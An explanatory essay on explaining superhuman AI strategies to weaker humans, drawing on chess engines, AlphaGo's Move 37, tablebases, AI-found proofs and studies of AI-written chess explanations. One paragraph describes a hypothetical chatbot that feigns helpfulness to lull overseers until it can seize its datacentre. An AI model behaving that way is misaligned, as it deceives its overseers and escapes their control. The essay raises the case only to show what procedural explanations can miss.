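# Can a superhuman AI's strategy be explained to a non-expert who cannot evaluate it directly?

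## What does it mean to explain a strategy to someone who cannot judge it?

Chess engines are programs that analyse positions and recommend moves. The best of them have played better than any human for about twenty years, and players now use them mostly as advisers. Suppose a club player goes over last night's game with an engine and stops at the point where she captured a knight. The engine recommends a quiet move instead, moving her king one square into the corner without capturing or threatening anything. It scores the king move +0.80 and her capture +0.10. She can see that the engine rates the king move higher, but not why. The fifteen further moves on the screen don't help her much, because they end in a position that she doesn't know how to judge either.

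When an AI recommends a strategy to someone who knows the field but is weaker at it than the AI, the listener cannot check the advice by working out the answer herself. In chess, researchers can measure what an explanation can still do for her, because they can score the advice. Measuring this is much harder in politics, where an AI might one day advise a minister on a negotiation.

### What the numbers on the screen mean

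A chess engine picks its move by search and evaluation. From the current position, it plays out sequences of possible moves and replies, stopping before the end of the game. It gives each position where it stops a score, called the evaluation. Then it works backwards, assuming that each side always picks its best move, and recommends the move that leads to the highest score. It skips most of the possibilities, because once it has found one reply that refutes a move, it doesn't need to check the others. In Stockfish, currently the strongest engine, the evaluation comes from a neural network trained on hundreds of billions of positions.

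A line is a sequence of moves and replies, and the main line is the one in which both sides play their best moves. The +0.80 beside the king move is the evaluation of the position at the end of its main line, measured in pawns. Chess players usually count in hundredths of a pawn, or centipawns, so the king move scores 80 and the capture 10. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) converts centipawns into a probability of winning with a formula from the chess site Lichess, 1/(1 + e^(−0.00368c)), where c is the evaluation in centipawns. By that formula, the club player's capture left her with a 51 per cent chance of winning, and the king move would have given her 57 per cent. The difference is real but small, and it isn't visible on the board.

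A strategy covers far more than a single line of play. Cui and colleagues define a complete strategy as a mapping from board states to moves, so it specifies a move for every position in which it may be the player's turn. An engine has such a strategy implicitly, because it returns a move for any position it is given. The king move is only the first entry. A typical chess position allows about 35 replies, so by the club player's fourth move her opponent has made three choices, and nearly 43,000 sequences (35 × 35 × 35) are possible even if she always follows the engine's advice. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out almost all of the strategy.

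### How wide the gap is

Elo ratings measure chess players' strength, and only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. A player's expected score per game against an opponent rated d points higher is 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)), where a win counts as one and a draw as a half. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) ranks Magnus Carlsen first in the world, at 2804 on the international federation's December list. The engine-testing group CCRL rated Stockfish at about 3650 in November. The 846-point difference gives Carlsen an expected score of 0.008 per game, or roughly three draws and no wins in two hundred games. The gap between Carlsen and a good club player rated 1958 is about the same.

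The figure is rough because engines and humans are rated in separate pools, and nobody calibrates the two lists against each other. Serious matches between humans and engines have also become rare. In one of the later ones, in 2014, Nakamura lost both halves of the match by 1.5 to 0.5, even though he had an older engine's help in two games and started the other two a pawn ahead. Engines have improved a great deal since. The Stockfish team measured the version of September 2026 at up to 44 points above its predecessor. Cui and colleagues mention that the organisers of the World Computer Chess Championship retired the event in 2024, after fifty years, on the grounds that building still stronger engines had no research value left.

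So even the best human players are now in the non-expert's position. Viswanathan Anand, five times world champion, said in a 2026 interview quoted by Cui and colleagues that humans can still disagree with an engine but can no longer argue with it, because "we have lost the ability to explain why". A grandmaster may dislike the king move but can no longer back that dislike with a reason that would hold up against the engine's lines.

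### Following, understanding and verifying

The club player might want any of several things when she asks for an explanation, and an explainer who gives her one can easily believe they have given her the rest.

She may want to follow the strategy, which means being able to carry it out even after replies she did not expect. She may want to understand it, which means knowing why it works well enough to use the idea in new situations. Or she may want to verify it, which means having good grounds, beyond the adviser's word, for believing that it serves her goal.

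A person can follow a strategy without understanding it or being able to judge whether it is good. Suppose a friend gives a chess beginner a card of replies to a particular opening ("if the bishop comes out, push this pawn; if the knight comes out, castle"). The beginner can play from the card as long as it covers what happens. He doesn't know what the moves are for, and his only reason to believe in them is that his friend wrote them down.

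Someone can understand a strategy without being able to follow it move by move or judge whether it is sound. Consider a chess player who has read that the purpose of a gambit is to give up a pawn so that her own pieces come out faster while the opponent spends time taking it. She understands the idea and would recognise a chance to use it in an opening she has never seen. Yet she may be unable to follow the play by the sixth move. Nor can she tell whether giving up the pawn is worthwhile in the position in front of her, because that takes more than knowing how a gambit works.

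A person can also have the ability to verify a strategy without the other abilities. Somebody who barely knows the rules can have two strong engines play on from the club player's position, a few hundred times after the king move and a few hundred times after the capture, and count the results. If the king move scores clearly better, that person has good grounds for thinking it the better move without taking anyone's word for it, because anyone can see a checkmate on the board. The same person could not play the position well or explain why the king belongs in the corner.

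Research on explaining AI systems has not always distinguished between following a strategy, understanding it and verifying it. One common test of an explanation is whether it lets a user predict what the system will do. In *Domain-Level Explainability*, Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues (2020) object that this test assumes an expert who understands the problem perfectly and can easily judge the right action. For a superhuman system, no such expert exists. Their example is the thirty-seventh move of the second game that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised professionals and went against centuries of received wisdom. An explanation that let a professional predict that move would have to achieve far more than the usual tests require. In practice, Andrulis and colleagues write, the human expert has to hand over something important without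 being able to check the advice completely. Their position paper, which contains no experiment, proposes a remedy from business planning, which is to show the expert projected futures, what-if scenarios, the risks, and how reliable the model itself is likely to be in the case at hand. These would help the expert follow the strategy and perhaps understand it, but would help less with verifying it, since the projections come from the same system whose advice is in doubt.

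### Procedural and causal understanding

The difference between following a strategy and understanding it is close to one that Biddulph (2025) draws in *Procedural vs. Causal Understanding* between two things an explanation can convey. Someone with procedural understanding knows how to execute a strategy and can solve a wide variety of problems the way the explainer would. Someone with causal understanding knows why the strategy helps and what reasons the explainer has for believing in it. Each can exist without the other. Biddulph knows that a tightrope walker has to keep the centre of gravity above the rope, but could not stay on the rope. Biddulph also takes ibuprofen successfully for pain without knowing how it works.

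The distinction matters because only the procedural explanation is easy to test. A tester can give it to a person or another AI, set a wide range of problems that it does not mention, offer no further help, and count how many the reader solves. A causal explanation of an AI's strategy is harder to check because nobody can look directly into the AI and see whether the stated reasons were the real ones.

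Biddulph then argues that if researchers look for procedural explanations, which can be tested, and require them to hold up in every situation, they should end up with causal explanations too. The more situations a list of instructions has to cover, the longer it grows, until it is shorter to state the reason behind them. A patient who wants to avoid pain in more and more circumstances has to learn which pains ibuprofen does not relieve, then which other substances do the same job, then how to make the drug, and eventually it is easier to learn how the molecule acts in the body. A chess novice who memorises the Sicilian Defence, a standard reply to White's most common first move, will improve for a while and then stall. To improve further, the novice has to learn why the opening is good, because opponents will not keep to the moves in the book.

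Biddulph's argument is good, but it depends heavily on the explanation being short. Chess has a perfectly robust procedure that contains no reasons. For every ending with seven pieces or fewer, programmers have computed tables that list the result of each position, and a player who looks up the right move each time will never spoil a win. Nobody learns from the tables why a move wins. Biddulph's argument doesn't apply to them because they are far too large for a person to memorize. An explainer has to compress a strategy to fit what a listener can remember, and compressing it brings in the reasons.

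A procedural explanation can also leave out the motive behind a strategy, as one of Biddulph's own examples shows. In it, a chatbot is friendly and helpful because this will lull its overseers until it can seize control of the datacentre. "Be friendly and helpful" describes its procedure well on ordinary days. A complete procedural explanation would add that the chatbot tries to take over when given certain permissions, which an overseer would very much want to know. But this addition would still only describe what the chatbot does under a condition, and the overseer would have to infer the motive. The explanation would include the addition only if someone had tested the explanation under that condition.

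Micah Carroll, commenting on the essay, doubted that more causal knowledge always helps. Carroll argued that people and machines with limited capacity often do better with a rough model than with a true one that is too detailed to use. Economists, for example, don't simulate particles. Biddulph largely agreed for ordinary purposes, but answered that the detail becomes useful only as the demands on the strategy rise. That seems right for the club player, who wants reasons in terms of kings and pawns. A full account of the network's arithmetic would be useless to her, even though it would be causal and accurate.

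Biddulph himself raises the most serious caveat, which is that an AI may pick up rules of thumb in training that work without anything in the system that amounts to knowing why. It could then pass on the procedure but no causal understanding, and asking it for reasons would not produce the real ones. Biddulph also thinks it possible, though he is not confident, that humans could not use any explanation of a superintelligent system's strategies, even to carry them out.

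### Who is listening

Human listeners differ enormously in what they can do with an explanation, even though their expected scores against the engine are nearly the same. Carlsen's is close to zero, and everyone else's is even closer.

A complete novice knows little beyond how the pieces move. If the engine's reason is that the king in the corner is safe from a check on the diagonal, the novice may not see why one check would matter, so the explanation has to begin by teaching what a safe king is. Instructions can still directly improve a novice's play. The weakest players Cui and colleagues tested, rated 800 or below, did better on puzzles with a written description of the strategy than without one.

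A competent amateur, such as a club chess player, already has the vocabulary. She knows what a passed pawn is, can look a few moves ahead, and can catch an outright blunder in a line she is shown. But she cannot reliably judge the position where the line ends, or tell whether the line leaves out a reply that refutes it. She is the most interesting case for this question because she knows enough to be persuaded by an explanation without being able to notice when it is wrong.

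A grandmaster who has seen the main line can often work out the reason for a move without help. Recognising a good idea is easier than finding one, and this is true in other games too. Andrulis and colleagues quote William Lee, a professional who lost at the video game Dota 2 to OpenAI Five, a team of AI players. Lee said that when the bots made a new play "it clicks in my head", and that human players had since copied their style. Anand's complaint is about the moves whose reason a grandmaster still cannot see. For those moves, the grandmaster is in much the same position as a club player, though with better instincts and more explanations already ruled out.

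Political advice has the same range of listeners, from a voter to a first-term legislator to a minister with thirty years of negotiating experience, but it lacks nearly everything that makes chess convenient for testing explanations. Chess players agree on what winning is, anyone can replay a position a thousand times, and the engine's evaluation is accurate enough for researchers to check explanations against it. Nobody can replay a coalition negotiation, and the people affected may never agree on whether it went well. This makes it useful to test explanations in both settings. A method of explaining that fails with a club player despite these advantages has little chance with the minister, but a method that works in chess may depend on the scoring and not carry over to politics.

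## Why can't the AI simply show its reasoning?

The chess engine Stockfish has public source code, so a programmer could make it print every position it looked at before recommending the king move, along with every number its neural network computed. The club player could read any one of those positions, but there would be millions of them. The numbers would mean nothing to her however long she studied them.

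### Too many replies

With about 35 possible replies at each turn, there are about 43,000 lines after three opponent moves and roughly 52.5 million (35^5) after five. At ten seconds a line, the club player would need more than sixteen years without sleep to read them all, and they would cover only the next five moves of a game that might last another thirty.

The usual remedy is to leave out most of the tree. Cui and colleagues keep at most three replies at each of the opponent's turns, choosing the ones that the engine ranks best for the opponent. After five opponent moves that leaves 3^5, or 243 lines, about forty minutes' reading at the same pace, but it keeps only one line in 216,000. These are sensible lines to keep against a strong opponent, but the club player's opponents often play the fourth-best move or the tenth-best, and then she has no instructions. She can usually punish a bad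 reply, but she has to work out how herself.

One participant in an online discussion of AI planning argued that even a much stronger AI could not, in general, find a clever way to write down its whole strategy. Suppose a player wants to consult a chess AI once, before the game, to get all the moves she will need. The right moves depend on what the opponent does, and a plan that covers every possibility is too big to store, so she has to keep running the AI on each new position. The participant made the same point about science. The plan "Do some experiments and work out what the results mean" fits in a sentence, but a plan that spelled out the next step after every possible result would have to include the analysis of countless results that never occur.

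According to this argument, there are four possible outcomes when a person asks an AI for a complete plan for a large and unpredictable problem. The AI may find no plan, or it may run out of memory and time. It may produce a plan that includes continuing to consult an AI. Or it may give her one move at a time without explaining where the moves lead. In the last two cases, she gets useful advice but still depends on the AI after reading it.

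Others in the discussion doubted that the problem was this bad, since a plan could be short if the opponent's replies were nearly forced. This helps less than it seems to, because small uncertainties add up. If each reply were 98 per cent predictable, a forty-move line would survive to the end only about 45 per cent of the time (0.98^40). A better objection was that a perfect chess book would teach concepts instead of listing moves. It might contain a hundred new concepts as useful as "development" or "pressure", each summing up an enormous number of positions. The reply was that a beginner would still need practice to apply the concepts, decide what to do when two of them conflict, and avoid blunders. Nobody has written such a book, so the question is open for chess as a whole, though people settled it long ago for some small parts of the game.

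### When a short rule replaces the tree

Suppose White has a pawn on a4, at the left edge of the board, and Black's king is on f4, five files to the right. The only other piece is White's king, which is too far away to matter. If the pawn gets to a8 safely, it becomes a queen and White wins. Can the black king catch it?

The king has up to eight moves at every turn, so even this tree is tedious to write out. Chess players use the rule of the square instead. They imagine a square with one side running from the pawn to the promotion square, here from a4 to a8, and the opposite side on the e-file. With White to move, the black king catches the pawn only if it is already inside the square. With Black to move, the king also catches it if it can step inside at once. On f4 the king is one file outside, so it catches the pawn only if Black moves first.

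A beginner can check both cases on a board. With Black to move, the king goes to e5, d6, c7 and b7 while the pawn goes to a5, a6, a7 and a8, and then the king takes the new queen. With White to move, the king has only reached c7 when the pawn promotes, too far away to take the queen. The reason is as simple as the rule. A king moves diagonally as fast as it does in a straight line, so it needs five moves to reach a8. The pawn needs four, so the king can catch it only if Black moves first.

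The rule applies only if nothing stands in the king's way, and a pawn that hasn't moved yet counts as one square further on because its first move can be a double step. With these additions, the beginner can follow, understand and verify the strategy from a few sentences. The rule is short because the result depends only on two distances and whose turn it is.

A rule can also be short, cover every position and still be bad. Cui and colleagues give an example from noughts and crosses, for the player who goes second: win if you can, otherwise block a win, otherwise take the centre, then a corner, then a side. This rule draws against an opponent who starts in the centre, but it can lose to one who starts in a corner and, after the second player takes the centre, adds the opposite corner. Following the rule, the second player then takes one of the two remaining corners. The opponent takes the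 other and threatens to win in two places at once. Anyone can discover this flaw by playing the game out, but a listener given a similarly neat rule for chess usually can't.

At the other extreme are the seven-piece endgame tables, known as tablebases. Programmers build them backwards, starting with every position in which one side is already checkmated, then adding every position from which the other side can give mate, and so on. There are about 424 trillion positions with exactly seven pieces, and the most compact table for them takes up 18.4 terabytes. The longest win with seven pieces or fewer takes 549 moves with best play by both sides. The eight-piece tables are still unfinished, but a search in 2021 turned up a win that needs 584 moves just to reach a decisive capture or promotion. (In a tournament such wins would mostly come to nothing, because a player may claim a draw after fifty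 moves without a capture or a pawn move.)

Nobody knows a rule for finding the moves of the 549-move win without the table. The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through some earlier wins of more than two hundred moves and concluded that a grandmaster understands them no better than someone who learned the game the day before. The tables have also disproved rules that people believed. A king and two bishops generally beat a king and knight, although the win can take 78 moves. In 1851 Bernhard Horwitz and Josef Kling had proposed that the side with the knight could draw by setting up a particular defensive position.

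This doesn't prove that the long wins have no short explanation. The grandmaster John Nunn wrote three books based on a close study of endgame tables, so people can describe in words part of what the tables contain.

### The judgement at the end of the line

Even if the club player read all 243 lines, she would reach 243 positions she can't judge. The engine scores those positions with its neural network, so it has no further moves to show her that would explain the scores.

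AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit uses AlphaGo to illustrate this problem in *Limits to Legibility* (2022). AlphaGo's search is easy to show because the argument is just a sequence of board positions. Its neural network produces something more like a feeling about how promising a position is. That feeling depends on a huge number of games taken together, and it is extremely hard to say how any one of them contributed. So AlphaGo could show its search, but this would leave out the more important part of its reasoning.

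The search tree seems easier to read than the network because it can be cut down to a readable number of lines that each make sense on their own. This was the reply to one reader, who objected that the two were equally unreadable, since the full tree is far too big for anyone to read and the network is only a very long list of arithmetic. A person can learn something about the strategy from 243 well-chosen lines, but not from 243 of the network's multiplications.

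Kulveit points out that a programmer could easily modify AlphaGo to pick out a few continuations that agree with the network's score. These examples might convince the listener, but they would give her only a superficial idea of why the network scored the position as it did, because the program would have chosen them to fit a score it already had. The main line on the club player's screen is somewhat better, since the engine did base its +0.80 on the position at the end of that line, but she still doesn't know what is good about that position.

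Kulveit thinks human experts work in much the same way. They often reach a conclusion by trained intuition and produce an argument for it afterwards. If someone refutes the argument, they don't change their minds, because the conclusion never depended on it. Demanding reasons can therefore do harm, because it encourages experts to invent them. A Go master who played only the moves he could best justify would become a much weaker player. A listener who refutes a poor argument may also discard the good judgement behind it. Kulveit would rather have experts admit that they are relying on intuition and say what it was trained on, for instance years of play at national level.

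A chess player who commented on the essay suggested a more practical approach. When the solution to a puzzle makes no sense, this player turns on the engine and tries other moves until the reason becomes clear, such as a bishop blocking something. The same method could justify AlphaGo's moves. The listener would choose the move she would play instead, and AlphaGo would play on from there so that she sees her idea lose. The commenter also saw limits to this approach. A single question can take a whole game to answer, and the answer may raise more questions. The program only shows that one move does better than another, so the listener still has to work out which concept she was missing.

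The method works best on blunders, where the punishment comes quickly and is easy to see. The club player's capture was a smaller mistake that left her with a 51 per cent chance of winning instead of 57. If she plays it out against the engine's best replies, she may well see nothing go wrong for twenty moves. Go players have this problem more often. Another commenter noted that a two-point gain over the alternative can make a move very good, and that a hundred moves may pass before anyone can see the gain.

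### Move 37

AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol is the best-known case of a machine's move that experts couldn't explain. It was a shoulder hit, a common way of pressing on an enemy stone from diagonally above, but further from the edge than players normally put it. Michael Redmond, a professional commentating on the game, placed the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, assuming that somebody had relayed the move incorrectly. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) recounts that the commentators almost unanimously said no human would play there, and that DeepMind's engineers estimated the chance of a human doing so at 1 in 10,000. Lee took more than twelve minutes to answer and went on to lose. He said he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine for calculating probabilities, but this move convinced him that it was creative.

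Later engines rate the move as good but not extraordinary. The main developer of KataGo, an open-source Go program, reports that the evaluation hardly changes over Move 37 and the two or three moves after it. Both players had alternatives that were about as good, and Lee's reply was fine, so the move did not win the game. Finding it doesn't take a deep search, since a recent KataGo network gives it about a quarter of the total weight before searching at all. That figure measures how strongly a network favors the move, while the engineers' 1 in 10,000 measures how likely a human is to choose it. Although the two measures are different, together they show how far the network's preferences were from a human's.

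Move 37 is a good test of what an explanation can do because, according to the developer, a strong player can already see the plausible continuations and the shapes they lead to. The hard part is judging whether those shapes will be worth having over the next fifty to a hundred moves, which neither a person nor a program could settle by brute force. The developer therefore doubts that anyone could practically explain the move in words. Someone could give an explanation that stopped people asking, but a real one would be hard to give. If professionals now have a better feel for such moves, they probably got it mostly by practising with engines and playing others who had done the same.

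The developer also says that Go programs are furthest ahead of people in this kind of judgement, and that professionals can still occasionally beat the best programs in sharp positions that depend on exact calculation. If that is right, the reasoning a Go program could most easily show is its calculation, where its lead is smallest. Chess engines are far ahead in calculation too, so a chess player can learn more from their lines.

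Biddulph, who drew the distinction between procedural and causal understanding, had publicly offered up to $100 for a very good explanation of Move 37 and was willing to spend up to eight hours studying the explanation. He hoped it would let him look at several similar boards, say where such a move would work, and explain why. He expected understanding to grow fairly smoothly with effort, even in very difficult fields. For example, a half-hour video can give people a vague idea of Grover's algorithm, a search method for quantum computers that they could never have invented. Most of the AI strategies he knew of also seemed easy to grasp once explained. OpenAI Five, for instance, gave supporting characters more early resources than human teams usually did. Move 37 was the closest he had found to a counterexample.

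The KataGo developer's account partly supports Biddulph. The developer doesn't think Move 37 belongs in a different category from the surprising moves of top human players, which most strong amateurs wouldn't consider either. This suggests that skill increases gradually from the amateur to the machine. But players seem to improve mainly by playing, whereas Biddulph hoped to learn by reading. Grover's algorithm is also an easier case than it looks, because it comes with a proof. A viewer who wants more than a vague idea can check each step, but nobody can offer a proof like that for Move 37.

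### What a proof has that a strategy lacks

Recent mathematics shows how much difference this makes. In 2009 the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis published a conjecture about polynomials. If true, it would mean that on random data a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions exponentially faster than an ordinary one. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced that its research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had found a proof on the third day of a run. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step by computer, accepted the proof.

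Aaronson was then in the club player's position, with a result from a system that had outdone him on his own subject. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had not yet understood the proof but believed it because it had a Lean certificate and human experts had checked and understood it. Four of those experts had already written an exposition for others.

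The certificate is enough to verify a proof that nobody understands. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, produced with the company's Claude models. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 035* of the newsletter *The Hallway Track* that there was no paper for humans to read, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Volunteers confirmed in a day that the proof was correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent programs checked the proof itself. Human judgement was needed mainly to make sure that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis, and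 experts had already vetted that. Torres points out that none of these checks explains the proof.

A chess strategy can have a certificate of this kind if it ends in a forced checkmate or leads into a tablebase. A program can verify a tablebase by checking that each position's listed result agrees with the results one move later. The club player's king move has no such certificate. Its +0.80 is a network's estimate of an undecided position, and nobody has proved that the move is better than the capture. For most strategies outside games and mathematics, nobody could even write down the statement to be proved.

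## What must an explanation contain for a weaker chess player to follow it?

The club player can play the strategy well without a proof that her king belongs in the corner, which nobody can give her. An explanation helps her follow the strategy if she plays better with the explanation than without it, and an engine can measure the improvement. Cui and colleagues measured this for short written descriptions of engine strategies, with both language models and people as the players.

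### From the engine's tree to a paragraph

They used puzzles, which are positions where the best play leads to a much better result than most other play. Each puzzle has a fixed length. In a short one, the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player moves again.

The method starts from the pruned tree, which keeps three replies at each of the opponent's turns. For the short puzzle, the tree has seven moves: the engine's first move, three replies and the engine's answer to each. A program writes this tree as structured text and passes it and the position to a language model. The model's instructions are to write a description that another player could use to carry out the strategy and to "Keep it short and sweet."

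Then a player who has only the position and the description tries to solve the puzzle. After the player's first move, the program tries up to three replies and collects the player's answer to each. The engine scores the resulting positions, and the game continues from the one worst for the player. If the answers leave the player with winning chances of 85, 80 and 30 per cent, the game continues from the position with the 30 per cent chance. This repeats until the puzzle ends. The player's score is the engine's evaluation of the last position, converted into a probability of winning.

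Testing only the main line would miss flaws like the one in the noughts-and-crosses rule. A complete search for the most damaging play would need far too many moves from the player, so Cui and colleagues used the worst of three replies at each turn. A fourth reply might do more damage, so the scores overstate the player's performance somewhat. When the researchers tried more replies, scores fell for every kind of help.

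### General ideas without moves

The main player in these tests was o3, an OpenAI model that won a chess tournament for language models in 2025. It played 100 Lichess puzzles, five times with each kind of help.

| What o3 had besides the position | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.622 |
| The names of the puzzle's motifs | 0.611 |
| o3's own description, based on the motif names | 0.648 |
| o3's own description, based on the tree | 0.813 |
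| The raw tree | 0.851 |
| For comparison: the engine playing for itself | 0.877 |

The description based on the tree closed three quarters of the gap between o3's own play and the engine's, while the names of the motifs closed none. These names were terms like "fork" (one piece attacking two others at once) that Lichess users had voted onto the puzzle, so the information was accurate. But a player who knows the position contains a fork still has to find the piece, the square and the moves that prepare it, and o3 could presumably look for forks without being reminded.

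The motif names raised the score of a weaker player, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from 0.195 to 0.320. The model scored 0.475 with a description that o3 based on those names, although Cui and colleagues found that o3 had added concrete moves of its own. With o3's description of the tree, it scored 0.580. So general ideas can help someone who wouldn't otherwise have thought of them, but concrete moves help much more.

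General ideas can also do harm when the writer has to guess the moves behind them. In one puzzle Black was in check, and the only legal capture was king takes the checking rook. Both language models, given only the motif names, recommended an illegal capture with the queen. Over all the puzzles, gpt-oss-120b's descriptions of this kind lowered o3's score from 0.622 to 0.519. After gpt-oss-120b criticised and rewrote its own text three times, o3's score fell to 0.421.

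Rewriting made explanations worse even when gpt-oss-120b was given the correct tree. In the puzzle with the checking rook, its first version recommended taking the rook and ended with Black clearly ahead. Three rounds later it still recommended the capture, but only after a long and mostly false analysis in which Black was "essentially lost" and could only hope to survive the checks, when Black actually comes out a rook ahead. With o3 as the writer, the same procedure raised the score from 0.813 to 0.851, as good as the raw tree. Longer explanations seem to help only if the writer can tell which details are true.

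Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, tested the value of concrete moves in explanations by deleting them. GPT-4.1-mini chose moves in endgame puzzles and explained them, and other language models tried to identify the chosen move from the explanation. On a subset of 50 puzzles, Llama-3.3-70B named the chosen move 68 per cent of the time from the full text. With every mention of the move masked, it managed 7 per cent, hardly better than the 5 per cent it got from the board alone. Nearly everything it learned from the explanations was therefore the move itself, though GPT-4.1-mini is a poor chess player and its explanations may have contained few good ideas to begin with.

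Even if the raw tree works best, it isn't always practical to give to the listener. With six replies at each turn, some trees were too long even for o3 to take in. Descriptions grow more slowly. In one puzzle, going from one reply to five lengthened the tree from 3 moves to 11 but only doubled the length of the description. In longer puzzles, the writer sometimes saved space by leaving out whole branches.

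Even a complete list of moves does not guarantee that the listener can follow it. Cui and colleagues repeated the experiment with xiangqi, or Chinese chess, which o3 plays badly. o3 scored 0.083 without help and 0.453 with the raw tree, while perfect play would have scored 0.651. The tree contained most of the answers, so a player who looked them up should have come much closer to the perfect score. The researchers suspect that o3 treated the tree as a hint and kept relying on its own weak judgement.

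### Thirty students and thirty puzzles

Language models are only stand-ins for human listeners, so Cui and colleagues also recruited 30 university students. They took 30 puzzles from *Chess Tactics for Kids*, a 2003 book by Murray Chandler, and used its printed solutions as the human-written descriptions. Each student solved ten puzzles without help, ten with the book's solution and ten with a description that o3 wrote from the engine's tree. The researchers rotated the puzzles so that each appeared in all three conditions.

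A description stayed on the screen for the whole puzzle. The students entered a move for every position in the pruned tree where it would be their turn, and the researchers then traced the most damaging path. If a student departed from the engine's best move on that path, the researchers stopped there and scored the position, because they could no longer ask the student for later moves. This makes the students' scores upper bounds too.

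Twenty-five of the students reported a Chess.com rating, which the researchers used to sort them into three groups. Perfect play would have scored 0.722 in every row.

| Players | Replies tested | No description | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | three | 0.437 | 0.531 | 0.513 |
| 800 or below | three | 0.396 | 0.494 | 0.453 |
| 801 to 1300 | three | 0.457 | 0.558 | 0.550 |
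| 1301 to 2000 | three | 0.553 | 0.622 | 0.581 |
| All 30 | main line only | 0.452 | 0.573 | 0.604 |
| 800 or below | main line only | 0.415 | 0.528 | 0.556 |
| 801 to 1300 | main line only | 0.459 | 0.584 | 0.641 |
| 1301 to 2000 | main line only | 0.569 | 0.663 | 0.657 |

Both kinds of description helped every group. Without a description, the average student ended up with less than an even chance of winning, even though good play would have led to a clear advantage. The weakest group did better with the book's solutions than the middle group did unaided. The strongest group gained least, probably because they had already found more of the answers themselves.

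The gains are still modest. When the test included three replies, the book's solutions closed about a third of the gap to perfect play, and o3's descriptions closed a little over a quarter. These students were given the right first move, usually with a reason, but many still went wrong.

On the main line, o3's descriptions look better than the book's and close more than half the gap. Most of this advantage disappears when the opponent may choose among three replies. The average score drops by 0.091 with an AI-written description, against 0.042 with a human-written one. Cui and colleagues conclude that the AI-written descriptions conveyed the main line well and the other variations less well. The final difference between the two, 0.018, is too small to show that people write better descriptions, since the spread in the students' scores was about 0.12 and the rating groups were small. But testing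 only the main line would have greatly overstated how well the students could follow the strategy.

When o3 played in the same test, the order was reversed. It scored 0.619 with the AI-written descriptions and 0.588 with the book's, and on the main line it reached the optimum with its own descriptions. So a description that works for a language model may not work as well for a person, which is a reason for caution about all results that have only language models as readers.

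Puzzles are also the easy case because they have one clearly best course of play and a mistake shows up within a few moves. The club player's two moves were only six percentage points apart, not much more than the spread between o3's repeated runs on the same puzzles. An explanation that kept her from making that mistake would be hard to detect in a test of this kind.

### One description, move by move

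In one of the 30 puzzles, Black has a knight on d5 and a queen on d7, and it is White's turn. White's queen takes the knight. If Black's queen takes the white queen, White's knight moves to c7, where it checks the king and also attacks the queen. The king has to move, and the knight takes the queen. Both sides have lost a queen, but Black has also lost a knight.

The book's one-sentence solution describes the first move as a temporary sacrifice that wins a piece, gives Black's capture and the knight check, and explains that White gets the queen back with a knight fork. From this sentence, a student can play the main line, which is short enough to check by setting it up on a board and counting the pieces. She might also recognise the trick in another game. But Black can also decline to capture the white queen and attack it by pushing a pawn to e6, and the sentence doesn't explain how to respond.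 A student who understands that White is already a knight ahead will probably exchange queens, but one who has only memorised the moves may not know what to do.

The description by o3 is longer and covers three replies by Black. If Black takes the queen, White plays the fork. If Black pushes the pawn to e6 or brings a rook to d8, White takes the black queen on d7. These answers are all sound, so a student who plays them will do well in the test.

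The reasons are less reliable. In o3's version, White's first move is "grabbing the d-pawn", although the piece on d5 is a knight. One participant pointed out invented details in the AI-written descriptions, and Cui and colleagues note that such errors can confuse a player into choosing a wrong move. The end of the description is also wrong. Taking the queen on d7 supposedly leaves White "a full queen ahead", but if Black has just moved a rook to d8, that rook takes the white queen in return, and White is ahead by only the knight. A careful club player could catch this, since the same sentence includes the fact that the rook move defends the queen.

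Neither error changes a single recommended move, so a student could believe both of them and get full marks.

### The next move is not enough

The simplest help an engine can give is to highlight the best move. Das and Chernova (2020), in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, tested whether people learn from that. They recruited 60 players online who knew the rules but weren't experts, and had them play nine simple endgames a day against Stockfish for three days. Players had no help in the first three and last three games each day. In the middle three, one group still had no help, while the others saw the best move highlighted.

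Two of those groups also got a written reason. At the time, Stockfish still scored positions with a formula that people had written by hand, a weighted sum of more than a hundred factors such as king safety or a pawn's progress. A program picked out the factors with the most weight and put them into ready-made sentences. It also warned players who were about to choose a move from the worst third of those available. One group received only these reasons, while the other could also see whether a move captured a piece, gave check or led to checkmate, which the formula did not include.

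In the games without help, the group given the fullest reasons won significantly more often than the group that had practised alone. Neither only highlighting the move nor giving only the reasons from the formula produced a significant improvement. The group given the fullest reasons also won more games than the highlighting group, though it did not do better on average move quality, and it didn't significantly outperform the group given the plainer reasons. With about 15 people in each group, the study can't show which of the added facts mattered. Beginners plausibly learned more from "this leads to checkmate" than from a statement about mobility, because checkmate was their goal.

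A highlighted move can even make the following moves worse. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues describe an experiment with about 300 players, from amateurs to titled masters, in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*. At critical moments, the players sometimes saw the best move. They played it, and then made more mistakes and took longer over the moves after it, where they had no guidance. In other games, they saw only a warning that the moment was critical. This helped less at the time, but the players went on to play better afterwards. Both kinds of help were better than none over the whole game, so the bare move is still worth having. Its drawback is that it leads the player into a position she hasn't thought about. (Another remedy is to recommend a move that suits her, which *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) found to work better for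 weaker players when help was limited.)

### The move the player would rather make

The club player wanted to take the knight, so she would like to know what was wrong with that as well as why the king move is good. Neither description of the fork puzzle mentions another first move that a student might have preferred.

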